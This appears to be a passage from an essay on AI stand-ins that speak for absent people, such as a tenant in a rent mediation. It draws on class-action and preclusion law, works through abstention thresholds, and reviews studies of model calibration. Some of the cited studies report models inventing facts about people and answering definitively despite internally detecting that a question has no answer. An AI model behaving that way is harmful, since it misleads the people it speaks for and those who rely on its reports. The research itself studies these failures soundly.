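A court judgment normally binds only the parties, meaning the people who sued and the people they sued, because anyone else has had no chance to present a defence, question witnesses or appeal. If a tenant sues over a broken boiler and loses, her neighbour can still bring his own case about the same boiler, though the first ruling may make a judge sceptical.

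Open Casebook's *Non-Party Preclusion*, teaching material that reprints two of the main Supreme Court opinions, points out that courts cannot give a separate hearing to everyone in a mass dispute. In a class action, one or a few people therefore sue for a larger group, and the result binds all its members, including those who never spoke to a lawyer. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 23, set out in William & Mary's *Rule 23. Class Actions*, allows this only if

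- the class is too large for every member to join the case in practice;
- its members share questions of law or fact;
- the representatives' claims or defences are typical of the class;
- the representatives "will fairly and adequately protect the interests of the class".

The last condition, known as adequacy, reflects a constitutional requirement that the Supreme Court applied in 1940 to a dispute about housing.

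### A family represented by its opponents

*Hansberry v. Lee* concerned an agreement, supposedly signed by about 500 landowners in part of Chicago, not to sell or let property to Black people or allow them to live there. The agreement took effect only if the owners of 95% of the frontage (the land measured along the street) signed. In an earlier case, *Burke v. Kleiman*, a landowner had sued four people to enforce it on behalf of herself and other owners in her position. Both sides accepted that the owners of 95% had signed, and argued only about whether the area had changed too much for the agreement to remain enforceable. The landowner won.

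The Hansberrys, a Black family, later acquired a property there that had belonged to one of the signers. Anna Lee and other neighbours sued to keep them out (Library of Congress, 2023). The family replied that the agreement had never taken effect, and the trial court found that the owners of only about 54% of the frontage had signed. But the court held that the earlier case had settled the question. The Illinois Supreme Court agreed, because it regarded *Burke v. Kleiman* as a class action for everyone whose land the agreement covered, and the Hansberrys now owned some of that land.

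The Illinois courts had therefore given the family a representative who had sued to keep Black people out of the neighbourhood. The courts' reasoning resembles a crude persona prompt, since they took one trait the family shared with the other owners and treated them all as wanting the same thing.

The US Supreme Court reversed the decision. Some owners might want to enforce the agreement and others to escape it, so someone suing to enforce it could not represent people with an interest in resisting it. The four defendants in the first case couldn't represent the family either, because nobody had treated them as acting for others and it was not clear that they had more to gain from defeating the agreement than from upholding it. The Court left states free to use class actions as long as the procedure fairly protects people absent from the case.

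The Supreme Court did not decide in 1940 whether racial covenants were lawful. According to the Library of Congress, it did not bar courts from enforcing them until *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948). The family's defence therefore still depended on being free to prove that too few owners had signed the covenant.

*Hansberry* allows an unusually direct comparison with having no representative. The family could use the 54% figure to defend its right to live there if nobody had represented it in the earlier case, but it lost that defence if the landowner had represented it, because other people had accepted a false figure. The Illinois Supreme Court held the family to the 95% figure even though it knew the figure was untrue. Losing a defence this way therefore doesn't depend on anyone believing the stand-in, unlike the false authority of the AI likeness at the Pelkey hearing.

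### Two friends and an old aeroplane

*Taylor v. Sturgell* involved two men who wanted the same documents. One of them, Greg Herrick, owned an F-45, a plane from the 1930s. In 1997 he asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for its technical documents on the model so that he could restore his plane. The agency refused because Fairchild, the successor to the plane's manufacturer, objected that the documents were trade secrets.

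Herrick sued, relying on a 1955 letter in which the manufacturer had let the agency lend its documents to people making repairs. An appeals court agreed that the letter had ended the documents' protection, but ruled against him because it found that Fairchild had restored the protection by objecting. The ruling assumed that a company can restore such protection after losing it, and that Fairchild could do so after Herrick had already made his request. The court noted that Herrick had not challenged either assumption.

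Less than a month later, Herrick's friend Brent Taylor requested the same documents. When he got no reply, he sued, seeking to challenge both assumptions. The lower courts held that the first judgment barred his case because Herrick had been his "virtual representative". The appeals court reasoned that both men wanted the same documents, that Herrick had the stronger reason to fight for them because he owned an F-45, and that the two were close associates. It also took Taylor's later choice of the same lawyer as a sign that he was satisfied with the lawyer's work in the first case, though there was no evidence that Taylor had known about that case.

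In 2008 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning, according to SCOTUSblog's *Taylor v. Sturgell*. It held that a representative's case can bind an absent person only if their interests are aligned and either the representative understood that she was acting for others or the court took care to protect the absent person's interests. Sometimes the absent person must also have received notice. Herrick had sued only for himself. The Court argued that a looser test would let judges create class actions after the fact without the safeguards of Rule 23, and would lead to expensive arguments about how close two people were.

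The Court kept six exceptions to the usual rule. A judgment can bind a person who was not a party if

1. she agreed that it would, for example by accepting another person's lawsuit as a test case;
2. she has a certain kind of legal relationship with a party, such as being the next owner of the same property;
3. a party with the same interests adequately represented her, as in a properly run class action or a case brought by a trustee or guardian;
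4. she took control of the first case;
5. she is bringing the new case on behalf of someone whom the first judgment binds;
6. a statute rules out further lawsuits, as in bankruptcy, and is otherwise consistent with due process.

The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to consider the fifth exception, which would apply if Herrick was secretly controlling Taylor's lawsuit. Fairchild wanted Taylor to have to prove that he was independent of Herrick, but the Court left the burden of proof with the side trying to block the lawsuit.

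Under the lower courts' approach, Taylor would have lost two arguments that Herrick never made. Omissions like these are a particular danger with AI stand-ins. The tenant's stand-in never mentioned the broken heating. If a court treated the stand-in's appearance as her hearing, she could lose the right to raise the heating as a defence to the debt, even though nobody had discussed it.

*Taylor* also shows why accurate prediction would not be enough. Herrick's aims closely matched Taylor's, but that did not give Herrick the authority to bind Taylor by losing his own suit. A developer could try to meet the Court's other condition by instructing a model to represent the tenant, but the instruction would not make the model answerable to her, as a human representative can be.

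### Virtual representation in politics

Virtual representation had already caused a dispute in politics. In 1765, defenders of a British tax on the American colonies argued that Parliament represented the colonists virtually, even though they elected none of its members, just as it represented the many people in Britain who could not vote. Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, replied that year that a tax on non-voters in Britain usually fell on voters and members of Parliament too, which gave Parliament a reason to keep it low. A tax on the colonies, he argued, cost British voters nothing and might even reduce their own taxes.

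The politician Edmund Burke gave the best-known defence of virtual representation in a 1792 letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe about whether Catholics in Ireland should be able to vote. He described it as a "communion of interests" and a sympathy of feeling between people and those who act in their name without being chosen by them. He thought it was often better than elected representation, because voters can choose badly while common interests are rarely mistaken. But he thought it could not last without some actual representation to support it, and he argued that Irish Catholics, who had no vote, did not have virtual representation either.

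Burke and Dulany therefore agreed that shared interests matter, and these are also the first condition in *Taylor*. The landowner in *Burke v. Kleiman* failed that condition more plainly than Parliament did, since she wanted to enforce the covenant that would exclude the Hansberrys. However, virtual representation left the colonists free to keep campaigning against the tax, which Parliament repealed in 1766. People bound by a court judgment have far fewer ways to reopen the matter.

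### Small claims and the right to leave

The strongest case for binding absent people is that many of them would otherwise get nothing. In *Phillips Petroleum Co. v. Shutts* (1985), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Class Actions*, a gas company held back royalties from landowners while it waited for approval of price increases. It eventually paid them $11.3 million but no interest. The average owner was owed about $100 in interest, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Three owners sued in Kansas on behalf of 33,000 owners.

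The representatives mailed every owner a notice describing the case, with a form for leaving it. The form was returned by 3,400 of the 33,000 owners, and the court also excluded 1,500 whose notices could not be delivered. That left 28,100 people in the class, most of whom had done nothing.

Phillips argued that Kansas could bind owners from other states only if they actively joined the suit. The company wanted this protection for its opponents because, if the judgment did not bind them, it would have to pay them all after a loss but could face them again one by one after a win.

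The Supreme Court held that, in claims for money, the absent owners' silence could count as consent if they had received notice, could take part or leave, and were adequately represented throughout. Requiring people to join would probably have defeated many small claims, because someone owed $100 may not return a form or know enough law to see why she should. The Court assumed that anyone with a large claim would probably already have a lawyer or have thought about suing. But it agreed with Phillips that Kansas could not apply its own law to every claim. More than 99% of the leases had no apparent connection to the state, according to Justia's summary.

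A simple calculation shows who gains from such a case. Let V be the value of a member's claim, q her chance of winning if she sued alone, k the cost of doing so and s what the class action pays her. She would sue alone only if she expected to gain from it, so being in the class leaves her better off when

s > max(0, qV − k).

Suppose someone has a $100 claim and suing alone would cost her $2,000. Any payment from a class action is a gain for her, and if the class loses, she gives up only a claim she would never have used. If another woman has a $50,000 claim, an even chance of winning and costs of $10,000, she could expect to gain $15,000 by suing alone. A class settlement that pays her $1,000 and ends her claim leaves her, on average, $14,000 worse off than having no representative.

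The right to opt out of a class action protects a member only if she reads and understands the notice. In the Phillips case, about 11% of the owners who received the notice opted out, which is unusually high. Cottreau (1998), in the *New York University Law Review*, cites a study of federal class actions in which the median opt-out rate was 0.1% or 0.2%. Members may have stayed in because they lacked information, had little at stake, or both. Researchers face the same uncertainty about users who never edited what their AI delegates wrote.

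The Court's assumption that people with a lot to lose will look after themselves also fits some groups better than others. It does not fit the many tenants who lose eviction cases by default, and a notice with a form to return would probably miss many of them too.

### Who checks the representative

Class members with only $100 at stake have little reason to watch their lawyer. Rutherglen, in the same law review, warns that this leaves the monitoring mainly to the other side. In *Shutts*, the Supreme Court treated the defendant's interest as a safeguard, because a defendant who wants a binding result must make sure the case properly covers the absent members. But a defendant also benefits from a representative who settles for too little.

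A judge must approve any settlement, which should stop the most blatant deals at the members' expense. Rutherglen points out that these are only the extreme cases, and that conflicts can also arise within the class or between competing lawyers. In the rent dispute, the landlord knows more about the heating than anyone else at the session. He may notice that the stand-in has left it out, but it is in his interest to keep quiet.

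Until 1966, the federal rules included a type of class action that represented absent members without binding them to a loss. They could wait for the result and join if the class won, or bring their own cases if it lost. This put the defendant at a disadvantage. A defendant with a 90% chance of winning each case, independently of the others, has only about a 12% chance of winning 20 in a row (0.9²⁰). It also has little reason to settle with a group whose members can all sue again.

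Finality also protects other people, such as a buyer who needs to know who owns a house or a claimant waiting for a court to hear her case, but the Supreme Court did not think this justified barring Taylor's suit. The FAA had warned that any number of people could sue for the same documents. The Court replied that earlier rulings would let judges dispose of repeated cases quickly, and that people seldom spend money on claims others have already lost. The FAA could not point to any such abuse in the parts of the country where courts rejected virtual representation.

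*Hansberry* shows that absent people can sometimes escape a judgment by proving later that their representative was inadequate. But the Hansberry family had to go to the US Supreme Court before it could rely on a fact that the trial court had already found.

### Agreements made through AI

An AI stand-in can also commit someone without a lawsuit, by agreeing to something in her name. A contract normally requires her own agreement or that of someone she authorised, but a judgment can bind a party who agreed to nothing, as long as the court has power over her and she received proper notice.

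American rules on contracts made by software are older than language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 also recognises such contracts if the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

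The main question is therefore whether the tenant herself made the agreement. If she installs an assistant and tells it to offer up to $200 a month, the offer is probably hers, even if she later regrets it. If a mediation service switches on a stand-in without asking her, it is hard to see what would make the offer hers. Under ordinary agency law, an agent can sometimes bind a person who never authorised it, but only if that person's own words or conduct made the authority seem real. The stand-in's claim to speak for her wouldn't be enough. She could still become bound later by accepting the plan, for example by starting the payments after learning its terms.

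A company that chooses to use an AI system is easier to hold responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision was about misleading information, not a contract, and it gives little support for holding the tenant to her stand-in's words, because the airline put the chatbot on its website, while she did not choose the system that spoke for her.

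The tenant cannot rely on *Hansberry* and *Taylor* if the landlord has already sued her, because she is then a party. The court can rule against her after proper notice whether or not a stand-in appears. But a stand-in's appearance may prevent her from reopening the case, as it could under the English small-claims rule in *Owen*.

If there is no court case, the repayment plan is at most a contract, and she can argue that she never authorised it. If a court later turns the plan into a judgment, she would generally have to persuade the court to set the judgment aside before she could dispute the debt. But if her stand-in wrongly tells the court that the heating in her building worked, a judgment based on that mistake would not normally prevent her neighbour there from suing over his own cold flat.

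## Stand-ins that stay silent, flag doubt or ask the person

The tenant's stand-in did much of its harm by answering questions it had no information about, such as why she had stopped paying. It could instead have declined to answer, flagged its answer as a guess or passed the question to her. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right and what happens to her if it is wrong.

### When an answer beats silence

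The two-stage comparison from the rent dispute gives a rule for a single question. Let V be the value of silence, meaning her chance of ending with a decision that suits her if nobody answers. In the original example, V was 0.80. Now suppose the stand-in answers and is right with probability q. A right answer leads to a decision that suits her, and after a wrong one she still has a chance c1 of winning a correction. Answering gives her q + (1 − q)c1, which is more than V when

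q > (V − c1) / (1 − c1).

With c1 at 0.2, the threshold is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The original stand-in was right only 65% of the time, so it should have stayed silent. The threshold depends heavily on the default. If the tenant faces an almost certain default judgment that no court will reopen, V might be 0.05 and c1 zero, so a stand-in helps her if it is right more than 5% of the time. Under the protective default, V was 0.96, and the stand-in would have to be right more than 95% of the time.

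The rule is based only on outcomes. Someone who thinks a false statement made in her name wrongs her regardless of the outcome can add a penalty of, say, 0.1 to every wrong answer, which raises the threshold from 0.75 to about 0.78.

Computer scientists know this as Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who worked out when a machine that classifies things, such as printed characters, should decline to answer. It should do so when its chance of error is greater than the loss from declining divided by the loss from an error. For the tenant, declining loses 1 − V = 0.2 and an error loses 1 − c1 = 0.8, so the stand-in should decline when its chance of error is above 0.25. *I-CALM* (2026) applies the same idea to language models by stating payoffs in the prompt: 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. A model that maximised its points would answer only when it was more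 than 70% sure. A quiz designer can choose these numbers freely, but for an absent person the value of silence depends on the default. A stand-in with one fixed threshold would therefore talk too much in a mediation that protects her and too little in an eviction court.

A stand-in that abstains on some questions has to tell its good guesses from its bad ones. Suppose it feels sure of 40% of the questions and is right on 90% of those. On these questions the tenant's chance is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, and on the rest, where it abstains, her chance is 0.80. Overall she gets

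0.4 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.848,

which is better than silence on everything (0.80) or an answer to everything (0.72). If the stand-in is right on only 60% of the answers it feels sure of, she gets 0.4 × 0.68 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.752, which is worse than silence. Confidence that has nothing to do with accuracy also does harm. The sure answers would then be right 65% of the time, like the others, and she would get 0.768.

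The calculation assumes that a stand-in's abstention leaves her in the same position as sending nobody. But if its attendance counts as her appearance, as a solicitor's did in *Owen*, she may lose the better chance of correction that comes with having had no say. If she does, an abstention is worth only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. The careful stand-in, right on 90% of its sure answers, would then give her 0.728, which is worse than sending nobody. To avoid this, an abstention needs to be recorded as her absence on that question.

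A flag works by raising c1, because a mediator who knows that an answer was a guess may be more willing to reopen the matter. If c1 rises to 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.60, and even the original stand-in is better than silence. This assumes that the flag does no harm when the guess is right. If the flag leads the mediator to ignore one right guess in ten, the threshold rises again to about 0.67, and the original stand-in falls just short of it.

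If asking her settles the matter, she gets the decision she wants, minus any loss from the delay. Asking is then better than staying silent whenever that loss is less than 0.20 of what is at stake. On the questions where the stand-in is right 90% of the time, asking helps less, and it is better than answering only if the loss is less than 0.08 of what is at stake.

### Whether a model notices what it lacks

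Litvak and Liu (2026), in *The Severance Problem*, tested whether language models notice that they lack relevant facts about a person. They invented ten people, wrote 30 requests for advice and listed the facts that mattered for each request, such as a heart condition for someone who wants to train for a marathon. Some prompts included a short summary of the person, with details such as age, roles and current situation. Some included a checklist of six areas of life that the model might know nothing about, such as health, money, deadlines and past experience, with the gaps marked as unknown. GPT-5.2 scored the answers. The table gives the range across five models.

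| What the prompt contained | Relevant gaps mentioned per answer | Answers with invented information |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.75–2.55 | 0–1.0% |
| Summary | 1.09–2.18 | 3.7–11.7% |
| Checklist | 3.53–5.80 | 0–0.3% |
| Checklist and summary | 2.89–4.24 | 1.7–4.0% |

Every model was worse at identifying what was missing when it had a little information than when it had none. The tenant's file is about as thin as these summaries, so her stand-in might have been more cautious with no file. All five models did give less harmful advice with the summaries. The prompt told the models to personalise their advice using the information they had, which may have encouraged them to fill the gaps. But more facts did not solve the problem. Even when Litvak and Liu gave Claude Sonnet 4 information on every area, it invented things more often when the facts were in a plain list than when the same facts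 were in the checklist.

In one example, a 67-year-old man whose prostate cancer is in remission asks for a letter telling his doctor that he will stop getting recommended vaccines. With only the summary, the model mentioned the cancer and wrote the letter. When it also had the checklist, it asked about his cancer specialist before writing the letter. A stand-in should ask before it puts a serious decision in someone's name. But this man had given a clear instruction, and it is also a problem if a stand-in won't pass on what a person wants to say.

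The experiment used invented people, a model judged the answers, and the models it tested advised a user instead of speaking for one. The checklist might not have helped the tenant much, because a broken heater does not clearly fit any of its six areas. A version for rent disputes would need to include the condition of the home.

A model may also detect that information is missing and answer anyway. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that they should not have answered definitively. One such question is how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often on average than the models they were built from.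 Their reasoning included expressions of doubt, but their final answers were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but do not report it.

The most important result for stand-ins is that training one family of models to follow instructions made them better at abstaining on most kinds of question, but worse on questions with missing context. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training material contained too few questions of this kind. A prompt that described when not to answer improved abstention. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

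How often a simulated person abstains can depend heavily on whether the prompt allows it. In *KnowledgeGain* (2026), which simulates readers of science news, people answered "I don't know" 24.1% of the time. The simulated readers never did, with or without personas. When the prompt offered that answer, they chose it 38.6% of the time. A developer can therefore tune a stand-in to abstain about as often as people do without making it abstain on the right questions. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), which gives models several kinds of input that may contradict each other, found that models abstained too often when the evidence was sufficient and too rarely when it was truly contradictory. In the contradictory cases, people abstained about 98% of the time, and no model did so more than 82% of the time.

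### Sure answers and right answers

The threshold rule also needs an accurate estimate of q. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models' confidence in answers to multiple-choice questions was largely independent of whether the answers were right. Models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. In one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer appeared as the user's and as high as 60% when it appeared as the model's. Before a stand-in speaks, a developer could check its guess by presenting it to a model as somebody else's claim. None of these studies tried this with guesses about a person.

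Sounding like the person doesn't show that a stand-in is reliable either. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, built AI twins of 710 people who had talked to strangers over video. Each twin drew on its owner's age, sex, education, personality ratings and excerpts from other calls. The team had the twins of 355 pairs of people hold simulated first conversations, then compared these with how much the real people liked each other after meeting.

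A model that rated the conversations predicted a pair's average liking with a correlation of 0.277, not far below the 0.321 it achieved from transcripts of the real calls. Judging for one particular person was much harder. When two people had liked each other to different degrees, the twins identified the one who liked the other more in 53% to 54% of pairs, which chance could explain. The team then told the twins how their owners had rated past partners. This made the twins' ratings more realistic on average, but the ratings depended so heavily on this history that substituting another person's removed almost all resemblance to the owners' judgments. Extra information can therefore make a stand-in seem better informed while barely improving its judgment. Ye and colleagues conclude that people should treat a twin's recommendations as hints and confirm them by meeting.

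Another way to measure confidence is to run a question many times and see how often the answers agree, but this may mislead. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) simulated 78 choices between designs from 29 real tests with 2,073 participants. GPT-4.1 picked the people's favourite in 53% of the tasks and the newer GPT-5.2 in 65%. GPT-4.1's simulated choices were generally more evenly divided than the real ones, so the model seemed undecided where people had a clear favourite. Less often, it gave the same answer every time when people were split. These are group preferences, but a stand-in that treated agreement among its own answers as knowledge could make both mistakes about one person.

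Consistent answers can also be a sign of caricature. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) tested AI personas of survey respondents. When ordinary personas were made to answer as consistently as people do, the personas in each political party converged on that party's most common pattern of answers. A stand-in could therefore give a firm and repeatable answer about someone because it had replaced her with a typical member of her party.

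Developers can improve a model's estimate of its own uncertainty without making its guesses much better. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers personality traits from what people write and gives more weight to stronger evidence. On social media posts, the system reduced GPT-5.4's average error only from 0.268 to 0.265 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it reduced the calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.109 to 0.071. On personal essays, the calibration error fell from 0.326 to 0.214. With a gap of that size, guesses made with 90% confidence could still be right only 69% of the time, which is below the tenant's threshold.

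It might be safer for a stand-in to answer only questions close to ones the person has already answered, and abstain on the rest, than to rely on the model's confidence. According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), Kim and Lee trained a model on successive rounds of the General Social Survey, and it predicted individuals' missing answers well but did less well on questions the survey had never asked. The tenant had never answered a question about her rent, so under this rule her stand-in would have abstained.

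### Whether listeners heed stated doubt

Flagging doubt makes correction more likely only if listeners treat a flagged answer differently. There is evidence that they do when an AI advises them. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which first-person expressions of doubt made people rely less on a language model's answers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites work by Kim and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues in which reliable expressions of doubt could improve trust, satisfaction and task accuracy.

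A stand-in's warnings need to be reliable. If it adds the same warning to every answer, a mediator may trust all of them less, including the right ones, and won't know which to check. But models often leave doubt out. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes research by Ulmer and colleagues, who attribute this to models' tendency to put helpfulness and decisiveness first.

People who get advice from an AI bear the result if it is wrong, so they have a reason to take its doubts seriously. A mediator who hears a guess about an absent tenant has less to lose. The judge at the Pelkey hearing trusted a likeness despite knowing it was AI-generated, and German legal professionals gave longer sentences after a higher roll of the dice, despite knowing where the number came from. Likewise, if "She would accept $300 off" is flagged as doubtful, the mediator could doubt the claim and still settle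 on a lower amount because of the $300. When a guess includes a number, leaving the number out may protect the tenant better than flagging the guess.

First-person doubt is also ambiguous when a system speaks for someone else. If the tenant's stand-in says, "I'm not sure I can pay more than $200," the landlord may think the tenant herself is unsure. The stand-in can avoid this by saying, "The system does not know what she can pay."

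A useful flag also states the basis for the guess, but this can backfire. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews experiments in which access to sources may have helped people spot wrong answers, while citations could increase people's trust in an answer even when they supported it weakly. "Based on her file" might make the guess sound more official than it is. "Based on her age, job and ethnicity, and nobody has asked her" gives the mediator a better idea of how little information the guess is based on. No experiment described here has tested how such wording affects a decision about an absent person.

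### What a question does to the person who answers it

Asking the tenant a question can make her less careful about what follows, even though it seems safer than guessing. Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or having a smart lock installed. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then got one plan that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one. For example, the smart lock had to be installed within a week, and a faulty plan would take two weeks.

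| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a plan | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions raised acceptance of good and bad plans by similar amounts, so they did little to help people tell the two apart. People who had answered questions felt the assistant understood them better. They were also more likely to accept a faulty plan when the fault was in a part they had answered a question about (60% against 43%), and less likely to point it out (23% against 37%).

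Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. The assistant used people's answers, so its plans suited them better, while people who answered no questions got random options. The experiment cannot separate the effect of better plans from the effect of feeling understood. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people may check an agreement about their own rent more carefully. Still, if the stand-in asks the tenant how much she can pay each month and then shows her a draft plan, she may approve it without noticing that she is also accepting the full debt of $2,400.

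So asking may not fully settle the matter. If it leaves a 5% chance of a lasting mistake, it is better than silence only when the harm from delay is less than 0.15 of the stake, down from 0.20. The person should be able to see the whole statement before it goes out in her name, including the parts she wasn't asked about.

Answering questions also takes time, and the people who most need a stand-in often have the least time to spare. The tenant missed the session because she was at work. If her stand-in could answer only four of ten questions with high confidence and asked her about the rest, she would get six calls. Six questions would be a much heavier burden for someone who types slowly through a communication aid. Many people may not reply, just as few Habermolt users ever corrected their agents.

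A stand-in can reduce this burden by asking only questions whose answers could change what it does. For each request, Litvak and Liu distinguish three to five facts that would improve a model's advice from the two or three whose absence could make it unsafe. The tenant's reason for not paying belongs in the second group, because it turns a request for more time into a dispute about the debt. The stand-in can ask later which day she prefers to pay. It could also get some facts elsewhere, for example by asking the landlord for repair records.

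In Litvak and Liu's study, the usefulness of answers from models that had used only the checklist rose from 3.24 to 3.51 on a five-point scale after one round of questions. Models without the checklist did slightly worse after receiving answers to their own questions. The quality of the questions therefore seems to matter more than their number, although the test used only Claude Sonnet 4 and the differences are small. Litvak and Liu warn that a checklist could become a way to collect personal information, and they recommend asking for consent. This is a practical danger in a dispute, because a landlord may learn about savings that a tenant disclosed to a mediation service.

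### People who remain unheard

A stand-in that abstains when unsure will probably abstain most for unusual people, whose views are hardest to predict. Unusual tenants would then get the default while ordinary tenants are represented. In the running example, a tenant whose stand-in answers with good reason has a chance of 0.92, and one whose stand-in abstains has 0.80. If the landlord decides each case separately, the second tenant is no worse off than with no stand-in. But if tenants compete for the same repair budget, her neighbours' better representation may leave her worse off.

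The greater danger is that a stand-in is confident about someone who is unusual in a way her file does not show. Suppose 100 tenants have stand-ins that are right about 90 of them. They might be right about 88 of the 90 tenants with typical views but only two of the ten with unusual ones. The typical tenants then have a chance of about 0.98, while the unusual ones have 0.36, far below the 0.80 they would have if their stand-ins stayed silent. The average across all 100 is 0.92, which does not show this gap. The tenant in the rent dispute would be one of the ten, because nothing in her file suggests that she, a hotel cleaner, has the money and is withholding it.

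Asking can help both kinds of unusual person if a service chooses carefully whom to call. If it has time for 20 calls, it could make most of them to people for whom the stand-in abstained, who would then speak for themselves. It should save a few for people picked at random from those the stand-in represented with high confidence, because otherwise it would never find the ten tenants the stand-in had misjudged.

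Some people cannot answer. If r is the chance that the person replies, and the default applies when she doesn't, asking beats silence only if the loss from delay is less than r(1 − V). With an even chance of reaching the tenant, the limit falls from 0.20 to 0.10. For a dead man like Pelkey, r is zero, and asking only causes delay. For a patient who may recover, r rises with time, so waiting can be worthwhile. A service should also find out why someone has not replied. It should try again if the message was in the wrong language or the call came during a night shift, but it should accept a refusal to take part as an answer.

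### Facts, ranges and provisional decisions

Between a full answer and silence, a stand-in can report only what someone has recorded, for example that the tenant works at a hotel, that the landlord claims $2,400 and that she has agreed to nothing. This avoids inventing a demand, but a selection of true facts can still suggest a caricature. A mediator who hears only about her job may guess the rest of her situation from it. The report should therefore also name the important gaps, such as why she stopped paying and the condition of the flat. It also needs a source for every fact, because language models sometimes invent facts, as Litvak and Liu's results show.

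A second possibility is to give a range of likely answers. Lin and colleagues do this for personality traits with a method called conformal prediction. The method takes people whose true traits are known, checks how much probability the model gave to each true value, and sets a cut-off low enough to keep the true value for at least 90% of them. For a new person, it reports every value that passes the cut-off. The ranges in the study contained the true value 92.1% to 97.6% of the time. However, they covered between 2.3 and 2.9 of the bands for each trait on average, and a range that wide can nearly always be right because it rules out very little.

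The 90% is also an average over everyone. The ranges could contain the true value for 96% of typical people but only 36% of an unusual tenth, and still be right 90% of the time. When the range is an amount of money, its ends may also act as anchors. A mediator who hears that tenants like her usually want between $0 and $600 off may settle on $300.

A list of possible reasons suits the rent dispute better. The stand-in could say that tenants fall behind because they can't pay, dispute the amount, or are withholding rent over repairs, and that nobody knows which applies here. The mediator can then ask the landlord about repairs. The list includes the tenant's actual reason, which is missing from her file, without claiming that any of the reasons is hers. It would fail if nobody had thought of her reason.

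The third option is a provisional decision that she can reopen. The table compares it with the earlier arrangements, with the value of silence still at 0.80. All the figures are illustrative.

| How the stand-in answers | Chance that she gets a mistake corrected | Accuracy needed to beat silence |
|---|---|---|
| In her name, with no flag | 0.2 | 75% |
| With a flag that listeners heed | 0.5 | 60% |
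| Provisionally, and she can reopen as easily as if she had been absent | 0.6 | 50% |
| Provisionally, but she has only an even chance of learning about it and acting in time | 0.3 | 71% |

The last two rows differ only in whether she uses her right to reopen the session, and most of the benefit is lost if she doesn't. Members of a class action seldom opt out, so a tenant who gets a notice about a provisional plan may not respond either. Even if she does, the reopened session can start from the old figure, and reopening helps little if she has already moved out.

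The decision would protect her better if it lapsed unless she confirmed it. Her silence would then not count as agreement, even if she never noticed the deadline. But the landlord could lose weeks waiting for a tenant who never replies. A mediator could limit that delay by having the plan lapse after 14 days and setting a new session for the day after, when the landlord could press his claim whether or not she had answered.
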